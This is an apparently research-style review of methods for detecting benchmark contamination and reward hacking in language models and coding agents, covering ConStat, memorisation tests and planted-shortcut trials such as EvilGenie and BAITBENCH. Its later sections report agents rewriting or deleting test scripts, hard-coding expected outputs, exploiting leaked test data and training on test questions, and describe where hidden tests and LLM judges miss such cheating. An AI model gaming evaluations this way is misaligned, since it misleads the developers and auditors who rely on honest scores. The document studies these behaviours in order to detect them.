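In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, so the curve predicts 37% on the original. The model scores 72% on the original, an excess of 35 points. Another model also scores 72% on the original, but its excess is only 4 points because it did well on the reference benchmark too.

The auditor uses a bootstrap to test whether chance could explain the excess. This means repeatedly redrawing the reference models and the questions at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the excess each time. The method accounts for luck in the choice of both models and questions. The lower confidence bound for the excess is twice the original estimate minus a high percentile of the redrawn estimates. For example, if the estimate is 10 points and 95% of the redrawn estimates are below 16, the bound is 2 × 10 − 16 = 4 points, which is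 above zero, so the excess is significant at the 5% level. The p-value is the smallest significance level at which the bound is still zero or higher. It is 0.01% for the model with the 35-point excess and 30% for the one with the 4-point excess.

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as a score that doesn't carry over to similar tasks, whatever the cause. Here the term is used more narrowly, for exposure to test questions during training, so a higher score than expected is only a possible sign of contamination. A developer who tries thousands of model variants and keeps the one with the best benchmark score can get such a score without training on any test questions.

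### A trial on deliberately contaminated models

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately contaminated. They trained 70 versions of Llama-2-Instruct-7b and Phi-2 on questions from four benchmarks and discarded 9 whose training had ended in a sudden spike of errors. Of the 61 models left, 46 had trained on the original questions and 15 on rephrased versions. Each model trained on only half of a benchmark, so the gap between its scores on the two halves gave the true inflation.

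With rephrased questions as the reference benchmark, the test detected 89.1% of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording. With new questions in the same style, written by GPT-4 Turbo, it detected 98.4% of all 61 models. The best competing detector, which looks for signs that a model has memorised the benchmark's text, detected 84.8% of the 46 and 70.5% of the 61, even after tuning on questions known to be clean.

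The wording of the reference questions matters because a model can learn an answer well enough to recognise a paraphrase of the question. Training on rephrased GSM8K questions inflated the score of one version of Llama by 50.4 points. The estimated excess was −6.8 points with rephrased reference questions, which made the model appear uncontaminated, and 55.7 points with new questions.

The estimates closely tracked the true inflation across the trial, with an r² of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. But for 17 of the 18 models trained on GSM8K, the estimate based on new questions was too high, by 4 points on average. This may be because some of what a model learns from half of GSM8K helps with the other half but not with questions written by GPT-4 Turbo. An error of 4 points hardly matters when the true inflation is 50 points, but many of the excesses the researchers later found in public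 models were only 3 to 8 points.

With new questions, the test missed only one contaminated model, a version of Phi-2 trained on GSM8K at a low learning rate. Its true inflation was about 5 points according to the main text and 6.45 according to the detailed results. The test estimated 2.3 points, with a p-value of 21%. This was one of only four GSM8K models, out of 18, with a true inflation below 10 points. The 98.4% detection rate therefore mostly reflects effects much larger than those an auditor might be looking for.

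All 61 models were contaminated, so the trial gives no false-alarm rate. The researchers examined false alarms in simulations where each question has a difficulty x and a model of quality m answers it correctly with probability min(1, e^(−x/m)). They simulated an honest model 1,000 times in each of several scenarios. If p-values are accurate, 5% of honest models should have p-values below 5%, 10% below 10%, and so on. ConStat's p-values roughly followed that pattern, but the paper doesn't give a numerical false-alarm rate. Comparing average scores produced far too many false alarms when the reference questions were harder.

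The simulated honest model was equally good at both benchmarks, but a real honest model may be much better at one than the other.

### Testing many models

An auditor who tests 20 models with legitimate scores at the 5% level will get one false alarm on average, and has a 64% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. Dekoninck and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to correct for this when they tested each reference model against the others. The procedure sorts m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most 5% × k/m, and flags the results at ranks 1 through k. Under standard assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flags at or below 5%.

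On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, the two smallest p-values with new questions were 0.24% for Mistral-7b-v0.1 and 0.41% for Llama-2-Instruct-70b. With 20 tests, the limits for the first two places are 0.25% and 0.5%, so the procedure flagged both models. Llama-3-70b, at 1.01%, was above the third-place limit of 0.75% and was not flagged, though an uncorrected 5% threshold would have flagged it. Llama 2's developer had already disclosed contamination on HellaSwag, which gives some outside support to the flag on Llama-2-Instruct-70b.

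For four other model families, the paper lists results with p-values below 1%, without correcting for multiple tests. These families include 18 models, each tested with new questions on four benchmarks. Even if none of the models had inflated scores, the 72 tests would produce 0.7 such results on average. One listed result is for StableLM-2-12b on ARC, a set of science questions, with a p-value of 0.68%. Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the 18 ARC tests would keep the finding for Yi-34b, which has a p-value of 0.20%, but drop the one for StableLM-2-12b.

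Correcting for the number of tests accounts only for chance. If two benchmarks measure different skills, a model can score higher than expected on one of them without cheating, and no such correction will remove that excess.

### Honest models with a large excess

Microsoft's two Phi models show how this can happen. When the reference was MathQA, another maths benchmark, Phi-2 scored 36.4 points higher than expected on GSM8K and Phi-3-mini scored 16.3 points higher. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning before it answers, but the MathQA test required it to choose an option immediately. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that small models trained for step-by-step reasoning could use that skill only on GSM8K. Consistent with this, neither Phi model scored significantly higher than expected when the reference was a set of new questions in the style of GSM8K.

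The choice of reference benchmark makes a large difference for other models too.

| Model | Score on GSM8K | Excess with MathQA as reference | Excess with new GSM8K-style questions | Excess with rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-2-Math-7b | 72.9% | 39.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Mistroll-7b-v2.2 | 74.5% | 29.3 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| OLMo-Instruct-7b | 11.8% | 8.9 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen-Instruct-1.5-4b | 6.5% | −25.4 | 5.4 | 1.6 |

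The score of InternLM-2-Math-7b, a model specialised in maths, appears heavily inflated when compared with its score on MathQA, but completely normal when compared with its score on new questions in the GSM8K format. Mistroll, one of the top small models on a public leaderboard, still scores about 7 points higher than expected when the new questions are used for comparison. The researchers suggest that this excess could come from selection among the thousands of models on the leaderboard.

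The Qwen result is odd because the test estimates a highly significant excess for a model that solved only 6.5% of GSM8K, while a smaller model in the same family solved 31.2%. A model that can do the maths could score this low if it often gives its answer in the wrong format, and the excess might reflect formatting differences between the two sets of questions.

### Contaminated reference models

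The difficulty-correction curve treats the reference models' performance as normal. If contamination has raised all of their scores on the original benchmark by 10 points, the curve will be 10 points too high, and a model whose score is inflated by 15 points will have an estimated excess of only 5. Dekoninck and colleagues removed Mistral-7b-v0.1 from their reference group after finding signs of contamination on several benchmarks. Testing each reference model against the others can reveal such an outlier, but not inflation that they all share.

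The researchers argue that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. But these scores don't show how much of a rise over several years reflects better ability. SWE-bench has been public since late 2023, so most recent models may have had some exposure to it, and it would be hard to find 20 strong models that certainly had none.

### What changes for agents

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on models that answer questions. Each benchmark had roughly 1,000 to 2,000 questions, and each answer cost little to produce. The entire project, including training the contaminated models, cost about $560 in fees to model providers and used one GPU for about a month. Running 20 reference agents once each on 500 original and 1,000 new coding tasks would take 30,000 attempts, each of which can involve dozens of steps.

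Published agent scores can't easily replace those runs, because they often come from different harnesses. The SWE-rebench results share a harness, but there are few of them. A straight line fitted to the five non-DeepSeek models in the table predicts SWE-bench Verified scores of 29.0% for the newer DeepSeek release and 29.8% for the older one. The actual scores exceed these predictions by 10.7 and 5.4 points, compared with raw gaps of 18.4 and 13.3 points. With only five reference models, the 95% prediction intervals extend more than 12 points in each direction, so neither excess is significant.

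The line also has to extend far beyond the data, since the five models solved at most 12.2% of the new tasks, while the DeepSeek models solved over 21%. This problem will recur whenever an auditor examines a record score, because the newest agent often outperforms every available reference agent. ConStat's imaginary random guesser would not help, because it would solve almost no coding tasks and so could only add a point at the low end of the curve.

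Small task sets also add noise. Suppose an agent scores 60% on 500 original tasks and 40% on the reference benchmark, and each point on the reference benchmark corresponds to 1.3 points on the original, as on the fitted line. With 105 reference tasks, a test at the 5% level would need a true excess of about 16 points to detect it 80% of the time. With 1,000 reference tasks, it would need about 7 points. These figures leave out uncertainty in the fitted line, but some of the noise from task choice cancels because the reference agents attempt the same tasks.

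Running the same tasks more times would do little to narrow the confidence intervals. In *OWE-Bench*, where 14 models each attempted 26 engineering tasks eight times, including the variation between attempts changed the confidence intervals by at most 0.3 points. *Harness or Model?* (2026), which compares coding agents on a private set of tasks, reports confidence intervals 11 to 17 points wide. It was designed to detect differences of 8 to 10 points, a figure later raised to about 12.

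Larger collections of tasks now exist. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 Python tasks in monthly sets, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) offers 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. But the V2 tasks are also intended for training. A model trained on thousands of similar bug fixes may improve on both SWE-bench and the reference tasks, and ConStat would then find no excess. The model could really have become better at fixing bugs in public Python projects, even if the improvement doesn't extend to other programming work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) instead uses new tasks written by experts and keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. This makes it harder for developers to train on them, but the set is small for statistical tests.

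A shared exploit can also hide an inflated score. If agents can find official fixes through web search on both benchmarks, both scores will rise and there may be no excess, even when the tasks are newer than the model. If only the original benchmark has the loophole, an agent may show a large excess without any contamination. To establish contamination, an auditor needs evidence that the model was trained on the benchmark's questions or answers.

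## Tests for memorised benchmark questions

The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data for the benchmark's questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two NVIDIA models, describes searching the data for the later stages of training for exact copies, paraphrases and leaked answers. The developers removed 20,671 samples, which made up about 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked.

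Outside auditors can rarely see a model's training data, so they have to infer from the model's behaviour whether the data included the benchmark questions. Most tests use the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text, because training on a text tends to raise these probabilities. Anyone can obtain these probabilities from an open-weight model, but many commercial services return only the generated text.

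| Test | What it needs from the model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the published order | Token probabilities | A benchmark published in random order |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities | Similar texts that the model has certainly not seen |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | Other models' results on the same benchmark |
| Completion of a partly shown question | Generated text | New questions in the same style, and other models' completions |

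### Preference for the published order

A benchmark is usually a file that lists its questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should have no particular preference for it. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, built a statistical test on this idea. The auditor joins the questions into one long text in the published order, calculates its probability under the model, and does the same for m random shuffles. The p-value is

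p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If the published order is more probable than all of 99 shuffles, p is 1%.

The test guarantees a limit on false alarms if the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the benchmark's makers produced the file. For a clean model, one that never saw the file, the published order is then like any other shuffle and is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. An auditor who flags p-values of 5% or less has at most a 5% chance of flagging a clean model. This limit holds exactly for a benchmark of any size, however good the model is and however hard the questions are. But the probability is calculated over all possible orders of the file, and only one was published. If that order happens to read unusually well, several clean models may assign it a higher probability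 than the shuffled versions, so their false alarms are not independent.

With m shuffles, p can't be lower than 1/(m + 1), so strong evidence requires many shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also used a faster version that divides the file into blocks, shuffles the questions within each block, and uses a t-test to check whether the published order is more probable than the average shuffle. This version can give extremely small p-values, but its false-alarm rate matches the chosen level only approximately, and most closely for large samples.

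To measure how often the test misses benchmark questions in training data, the researchers trained a small language model on text that included ten test sets, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. Both versions of the test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and missed all three that appeared once. In a further trial, reliable detection took around four copies. The test can also miss a model that saw the questions in a different order or in another source. This is a serious gap for SWE-bench, because a model can learn the official fixes from the projects' own code without seeing the benchmark file.

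Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination in public models. The lowest of 38 p-values was 0.1%, for Mistral-7B on the easier part of ARC. If no model had seen any of the benchmarks and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 4% chance of at least one value that low. The test can give false positives when a benchmark's questions aren't in random order. The researchers had to exclude 14 of the 57 exam-style test files in MMLU because the test flagged them even for models that could not have seen the benchmark.

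### Dataset inference

Other tests look for signs that a model has seen the questions themselves. A single text rarely provides enough evidence, because a model can predict a text well without having seen it. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) combined weak evidence from about a thousand texts.

The auditor needs a suspect set, such as a benchmark, and a validation set of similar texts that were certainly not in the model's training data. The auditor splits both sets in half and calculates several scores for each text in the first halves, such as the average probability of its tokens and the probability of its least likely ones. A separate linear model learns which combination of scores best separates the suspect texts from the validation texts. The auditor then applies this combination to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look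 more familiar to the tested model than the validation texts do.

Maini and colleagues tried the method on the Pile, a public collection of text with training and validation sets. The p-value was below 10% for the training set of every subset. When both sets being compared came from the validation data, every p-value was above 50%, so there were no false alarms. However, accurate p-values would fall below 50% in about half of such comparisons, so the test's real false-alarm rate may not match the 10% threshold.

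The t-test can show only that the model's scores differ between the suspect and validation sets, and training is just one possible reason. Maini and colleagues showed this using one of the scores in dataset inference. They compared Wikipedia text from before 2023 with text from later articles, neither of which the model had trained on. The older text still tended to score as more familiar, with an AUROC of about 70%, presumably because the model had learned from other writing of that period. When both sets came from the same period, the AUROC was about 50%, even though the model had trained on one of them.

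It is hard to find a validation set for a coding benchmark because bug reports written after a model's training cutoff, though certainly absent from its training data, also concern newer software. A model could predict older reports better even if it was trained on none of them.

Several variants try to relax the method's requirements. Post-hoc dataset inference uses another language model to write a synthetic validation set. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only generated text, but the auditor has to train the model on part of the suspect set and measure how its output changes. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes another method for models that don't reveal probabilities, but it may fail if the model trained on fewer than half of the suspect texts.

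### Adding an example from the same benchmark

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) needs no validation set. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measured how a model's confidence in a text changes when another text from the same dataset comes before it:

Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after the example − average log-probability of x alone

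The CoDeC score is the percentage of texts for which Δ(x) is negative. An example usually helps a model that is new to the dataset, because it shows the format and vocabulary. A model that trained on the dataset has already learned the format and vocabulary, and the researchers suggest that the example may also disrupt the model's recall of the exact wording.

Across 13 models, CoDeC separated datasets used in training from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%. However, the unseen datasets, such as recent news, websites and benchmarks, also differed from the training data in style and subject. The researchers treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing it with other models' scores on the same dataset, since some unseen datasets score as high as 60%. Even a very high score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data, because training on closely related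 text also raises the score.

### How the methods did in an audit

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested dataset inference, its post-hoc variant and CoDeC on 25 models. Only 201 of the 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. In one part of the audit, the researchers took 2,000 texts at a time from the Pile, to match the size of a typical benchmark. Each method had 32 checks, half on text the models had trained on and half on text they had not, so a method that always gave the same verdict would have been right 16 times.

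| Method | Correct in the whole audit | Misses on the Pile, out of 16 | False alarms on the Pile, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 | 4 | 0 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 of 47 | 16 | 4 |
| CoDeC (uncertain results count as wrong) | 71 of 144 | 0 | 16 |

CoDeC flagged all of the Pile texts, whether or not the models had trained on them. Its developers might not consider this a failure, since it measures familiarity with a kind of text. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model saw the test questions, rather than the benchmark's official training questions, needs a more specific test.

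Post-hoc dataset inference failed mainly because 2,000 texts were too few to train a good generator of synthetic texts, so a classifier could tell them from real ones without any information from the audited model. When Zarzecki and colleagues used a generator trained on nearly all of each Pile subset, correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

Ordinary dataset inference did best on the Pile, where the validation set came from the same distribution as the suspect set. The researchers then tried it on three sizes of OLMo 2, a model with public training data. OLMo 2 had trained on the official training questions of GSM8K, but not on those of MMLU or the reading benchmark DROP. Dataset inference flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks at every model size, giving three correct flags and six false alarms. This is probably because a benchmark's training and test questions differ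 in difficulty or style. Since the method flagged every set of training questions, whether or not the model had trained on them, even the correct flags on GSM8K are weak evidence.

The method also failed to detect training on MedQA, a medical benchmark, in any of the seven medical models. The audit covered mostly maths, knowledge and medical questions and a set of Polish-language training data. It included no agent benchmarks, so the error rates for coding tasks could be quite different.

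### Completing a partly shown question

A model that has memorised a question may be able to complete its text from the beginning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and checked whether they reproduced the rest exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than both models, neither completed any. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

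*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this test flags problems that a model has not memorised. The study used seven models and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American maths competition. None of the completions matched exactly when the models were given 40% or 60% of a problem, but 8.6% did when they were given 80%. Three of the models might have seen the 2025 problems in training, but the rate was still 6.2% on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after the first 80%.

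Some auditors also count close matches, using a measure of overlap called ROUGE-L. A cutoff of 0.75 out of 1 flagged 2.1% of the AIME problems at 60% and 13.1% at 80%.

Short remainders also caused many of the flags on MATH-500. When shown 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25, counting close matches. Across the seven models, 49% to 73% of the flags came from remainders of eight words or fewer. Stock phrases explained only about a fifth of the flags. More often, the beginning of a problem made its ending predictable, for example because the last words repeated a quantity already defined. Anand recommends showing no more than 60% of a problem and leaving at least 15 words.

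A model with no exact matches on 60 problems at the 60% cut could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 5%. AIME problems also tend to be longer than those in MATH-500, where a 60% cut leaves eight words or fewer in 36% of cases. Accidental matches are therefore probably more common in MATH-500, though hardly common enough to explain the 54.6% match rate for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Other models can help to identify endings that are easy to guess. Anand kept a flag only if the median overlap for models from other families was below 0.5. With 60% of each problem shown, this reduced the share of flagged MATH-500 problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the five models outside its family, the share fell from 5.8–9.8% to 0.6–1.6%. The remaining flags suggest that the Qwen2.5 models have memorised problems that the others haven't. But this calibration also removes flags for problems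 that several families have memorised, just as contaminated reference models can hide an inflated score in ConStat.

The test may also miss contamination that a model inherits. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on answers from a stronger model. The original model completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly, but the distilled one completed 2.6%, and the calibration removed most of the distilled model's close matches. The distilled model may still benefit from having seen the problems even though it can no longer recite them, or it may have forgotten them. Anand considers the result consistent with missed contamination but not proof of it.

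OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of a SWE-bench task when given only the task's number, which is hard to explain as a lucky guess.

### Detection after further training

*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examines how later training affects the detection of contamination. Wang, Li and colleagues deliberately contaminated models by fine-tuning them on half of the questions in each of six maths and science benchmarks, along with ordinary training data. The contaminated version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 47.2% on the benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for a model fine-tuned on the ordinary data alone.

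The researchers then measured how well ten detectors separated the questions used in training from the others. The best detector, which compares the model with a reference model, had an AUROC of 89.1%. A simpler one based on the probability of the model's own answers reached 75.5%. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers to other questions, these figures fell to 80.1% and about 61%. Every detector that started well above 50% became less accurate.

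Most of the inflation remained. The contaminated model scored 5.0 points higher than a clean model given the same reinforcement learning, compared with 8.8 points before. Some leading open reasoning models have had much more reinforcement learning than the models in this experiment, so a clean result from these detectors would be weak evidence that such a model never saw the questions.

Detection was even worse when contamination happened at the end of training. Wang and colleagues trained four finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions, and their average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. The ten detectors had average AUROCs between 46% and 66%. The models had become more confident on similar unseen questions as well as on those in the training data, so the detectors had little difference to measure.

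Some of the results are very noisy because two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, 15 seen and 15 unseen. An AUROC near 50% on either benchmark has a standard error of about 11 points. The experiment's ten detectors did not include CoDeC or the ordering test.

### From exposure to an inflated score

Evidence that a model has seen a benchmark does not show how much its score rose as a result. Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single copy of a benchmark in the training data barely affected performance. Stronger evidence does not reliably indicate a larger gain either. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, contamination produced the largest average gain, 11.8 points, in a model where the best detector's AUROC was only 63%.

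Wu and colleagues tried to link exposure to a specific gain. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's MATH-500 scores even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but found no reliable improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. They concluded that the training had helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised. But long arithmetic calculations differ from competition maths, so the contrast could partly reflect the choice of problems. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from learning to cope with the chat format used in testing, since the model scored far higher without that format before the reinforcement learning.

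If ConStat finds an excess score and a memorisation test finds exposure to the benchmark questions, contamination becomes a more likely explanation for the excess, though not the only one. A memorisation test that finds no exposure cannot rule out that the agent looked up answers, because these tests examine the model without its tools.

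## Trials with planted shortcuts and hidden tests

Checks for answer lookup and other reward hacking have to examine either the record of the agent's actions or the solution it submitted. It is hard to tell how well these checks work on an ordinary benchmark, because nobody knows which results were hacked. Researchers have therefore built tasks with planted shortcuts that the agent can use. They know what the shortcut is, what traces it leaves and roughly what an honest agent would score, so they can sort the runs into hacked and honest ones and count how many hacked runs a check misses and how many honest runs it flags.

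After planting a shortcut, researchers still have to determine which agents used it. They can rely on a person's judgment, a log of opened files or a rule built into the task, but any mistakes at this step carry over into the measured error rates.

### Hidden tests on contest problems

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, the agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem statement, a solution template, a test script, and a file of test inputs with their expected outputs. The agent could read and change all of these files, so it could copy the expected outputs into its program, make the program read them from the file, or rewrite the test script.

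The researchers removed a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. They ran these hidden tests after the agent finished. A program that only repeats the visible answers should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

Gabor and colleagues sorted the submissions into legitimate attempts, reward hacks and heuristic solutions. A heuristic solution handles only part of the problem. For example, it might work out small inputs properly and print 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. The researchers analysed nine problems separately, because their tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. On the other 145, the published percentages for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 correspond to these counts:

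| Submission | Passed all tests | Passed the visible tests, failed a hidden one | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| Reward hack | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An auditor who flags every submission that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one would flag six submissions, four of them correctly. The auditor would miss 29 of the 33 hacked or heuristic submissions, or 88%. However, 26 of those 29 failed a visible test and earned no credit, so they can't have inflated the score, though they still matter for measuring how often agents cheat.

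Among the 70 submissions that passed the visible tests, the check caught 4 of the 7 hacked or heuristic ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 63 legitimate ones, a miss rate of 43% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. With only seven hacked or heuristic submissions, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 10% to 82%.

These results depend heavily on whether heuristic solutions count as hacks.

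| Result of the hidden tests | Heuristics count as hacks | Heuristics don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, among all hacks | 4 of 33 | 1 of 3 |
| Caught, among hacks that passed the visible tests | 4 of 7 | 1 of 1 |
| False alarms, among other submissions that passed the visible tests | 2 of 63 | 5 of 69 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Under the narrower definition, the hidden tests catch every hack that earned credit, but most of their flags are wrong. An auditor who only wants a correct score may not need to choose between the definitions. Claude's two falsely flagged programs used legitimate methods but ran too slowly, so they deserved to fail. Claude would have scored 48.3% on the visible tests alone and scored 44.1% with the hidden tests. Only 42.1% of its submissions were both legitimate and correct, so the hidden tests removed six of the nine undeserved passes.

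The three heuristics that still passed did so because the problem's test cases covered its inputs poorly. The hidden cases were a random sample of the same tests and had the same gaps. The limit of ten hidden cases also weakens the check. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs will pass ten random tests about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and it would take 59 tests to bring that pass rate below 5%. If the whole collection lacks the inputs on which the program fails, drawing more cases from it won't help. Gabor and colleagues suggest asking a strong model to write a more comprehensive set of tests.

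Hidden tests also do not detect cheating that did not affect the solution. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, edited the test script on one problem but submitted a correct program. On five others it deleted the script after passing, apparently because it had been trained to clean up after itself. A check for changed files would flag all six submissions, though none gained an undeserved pass.

### What the LLM judges caught

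The researchers also asked several language models to classify the submissions from Claude Code and from Codex, which used GPT-5. Each judge saw the problem statement and the final program, but not the transcript or the test cases.

| Judge | False alarms on the 145 clear problems | Misses on the clear problems | False alarms on the 9 ambiguous problems | Misses on the ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
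| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

On the clear problems, GPT-5 had one false alarm and no known misses. It misclassified a legitimate program as a heuristic because the code contained an adjustable parameter. The two misses on ambiguous problems both involved a test case with a wrong expected answer. An agent had adapted its program to give that answer, which looked like an ordinary mistake to a judge without access to the test.

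The paper counts only 12 hacks among the 308 submissions, although its breakdowns by agent add up to 11. Only four of those were on clear problems. A model that found all four could still have a true miss rate of just over 50%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had four misses, so it seems to have found none of them.

The researchers read 27 cases, including everything that a judge or an automatic check had flagged as a possible hack, but they only spot-checked the rest. A hack that no detector caught would therefore count as honest work, so the true miss rates could be higher than those in the table. Claude alone had 33 hacked or heuristic submissions on clear problems, so some of the heuristic labels probably rest only on GPT-5's judgment.

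Over all 308 submissions, GPT-5 had a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 16.7%. For comparison, Gabor and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which evaluated GPT-5 on more complex engineering and research tasks and found hacking in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%). METR's judge had the same miss rate but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. If 2.3% of runs involve hacking, about 66% of flags would be right at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 30% at 4.6%.

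A single model's published hacking rate can also change with the definition of hacking. According to Gabor and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4 failed hidden tests 5% of the time on Anthropic's own coding tasks, while a classifier flagged 14% of runs. Anthropic did not publish error rates for the classifier. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 labelled 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions as reward hacks, or 25.3% when heuristic solutions were included.

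### A judge compared with human auditors

The contest programs are short, so a judge can read all of the relevant code at once. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours and one GPU to train a small language model to do well on a given test. Auditors published rulings for 90 of 91 runs on whether the agent had put test questions into the training data or used a forbidden model, and they found cheating in 11.

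Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) used these rulings to check their own detector in *Open-Endedness Bench*. A language model reads the agent's record five steps at a time and extracts the actions. It then judges three times whether each change the agent made breaks a rule, and the majority answer is used. The detector flags a run if it finds any violation. Without access to the rulings, it flagged 10 of the 11 cheating runs. It missed one in which the script that prepared the training data never appeared in the record.

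Shi and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but their results by task imply one. The detector flagged 23 of the 91 runs, including the 10 cheating runs, so it must have flagged 12 or 13 of the 79 runs that the auditors cleared (15% or 16%), depending on whether it flagged the one run without a ruling. Fewer than half of the flags matched a finding of cheating.

Some of these flags may be correct, because the detector applies broader rules than the auditors did. It also flags an agent that repeats the same training with different random seeds and keeps the highest score, or that reports its score on part of the test as its score on the whole. A run flagged for choosing the best seed is a false alarm if the question is whether the agent trained on test questions. But selection may still have inflated its score, as it can when a developer reports the best of several runs.

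On five of the six tests, the published averages imply that no flagged run had more than one violation. Requiring two violations for a flag would remove most of the disputed flags, but the detector would miss at least 3 of the 11 cheating runs. The detector also takes a lot of compute, with a median of 652 calls to the language model per run.

### Scores on fresh data

In machine-learning tasks, an evaluator can often check a score by recalculating it on data the agent has never seen. *BAITBENCH* has three kinds of task built for this check. In each, the agent writes a program to make predictions and repeatedly scores it on a public test set, which contains a planted shortcut that is missing from a held-out set.

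The first task gives several rows of data to each of a number of entities, which could represent users or devices. A row's target value is

target = part predictable from the features + fixed offset for the entity + noise

with 40%, 40% and 20% of the variance in the three parts. An honest model can learn only the predictable part. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, its typical error can't be lower than √0.6, or about 0.77. But every entity in the public test set also has four rows in the training data. An agent that averages their targets recovers the offset as well and reduces the error to about 0.5. The held-out set contains only new entities, so their offsets can't be looked up.

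In the second task, the training data contains near-copies of each public test row with the same target. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an agent can score above 50% only by luck or by cheating.

Two LLM judges assessed about 1,260 runs by seven agents and labelled 57.1% as reward hacking on average. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. By task, the rate was 82.5% on the one with repeated entities, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. Telling the agents not to rely on leaks or other shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

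On the first two tasks, the median increase in error from the public set to the held-out set was 1.005 for runs labelled as hacking and 0.012 for the rest. On the coin-flip task, the median drop in accuracy was 25 points for runs labelled as hacking and half a point for the rest. But around 70% of the runs not labelled as hacking also did at least slightly worse on the held-out set, so an auditor who treated any drop in performance as a sign of hacking would wrongly flag most of them.

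Small drops are expected when an agent tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest public score. The smallest coin-flip task has only 20 public test rows, so a random guesser's score has a standard error of 11 points. The best of ten independent random guessers would score about 67% on average, then fall back to 50% on fresh data. The two judges disagreed most on this task, where one labelled 11.7% of runs as hacking and the other 21.0%.

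The judges saw the held-out scores and were instructed to label a run as hacking if it showed the expected gap, so the large difference between hacked and other runs does not give an independent error rate for the comparison. *BAITBENCH* treats the result as a check that the labels are coherent. Human reviewers labelled 31 cases, chosen mostly because they were difficult. Each judge agreed with the reviewers on 19 of 25 cases after unclear verdicts were excluded.

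A large gap doesn't show intent either. A nearest-neighbour model is a standard method that predicts a value by copying from the most similar training rows, so it would exploit the near-copies automatically. The judges were told to count such a result as hacking even if the code contained no deliberate exploit. In 404 of the 681 runs that both judges labelled as hacking, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in its own writing.

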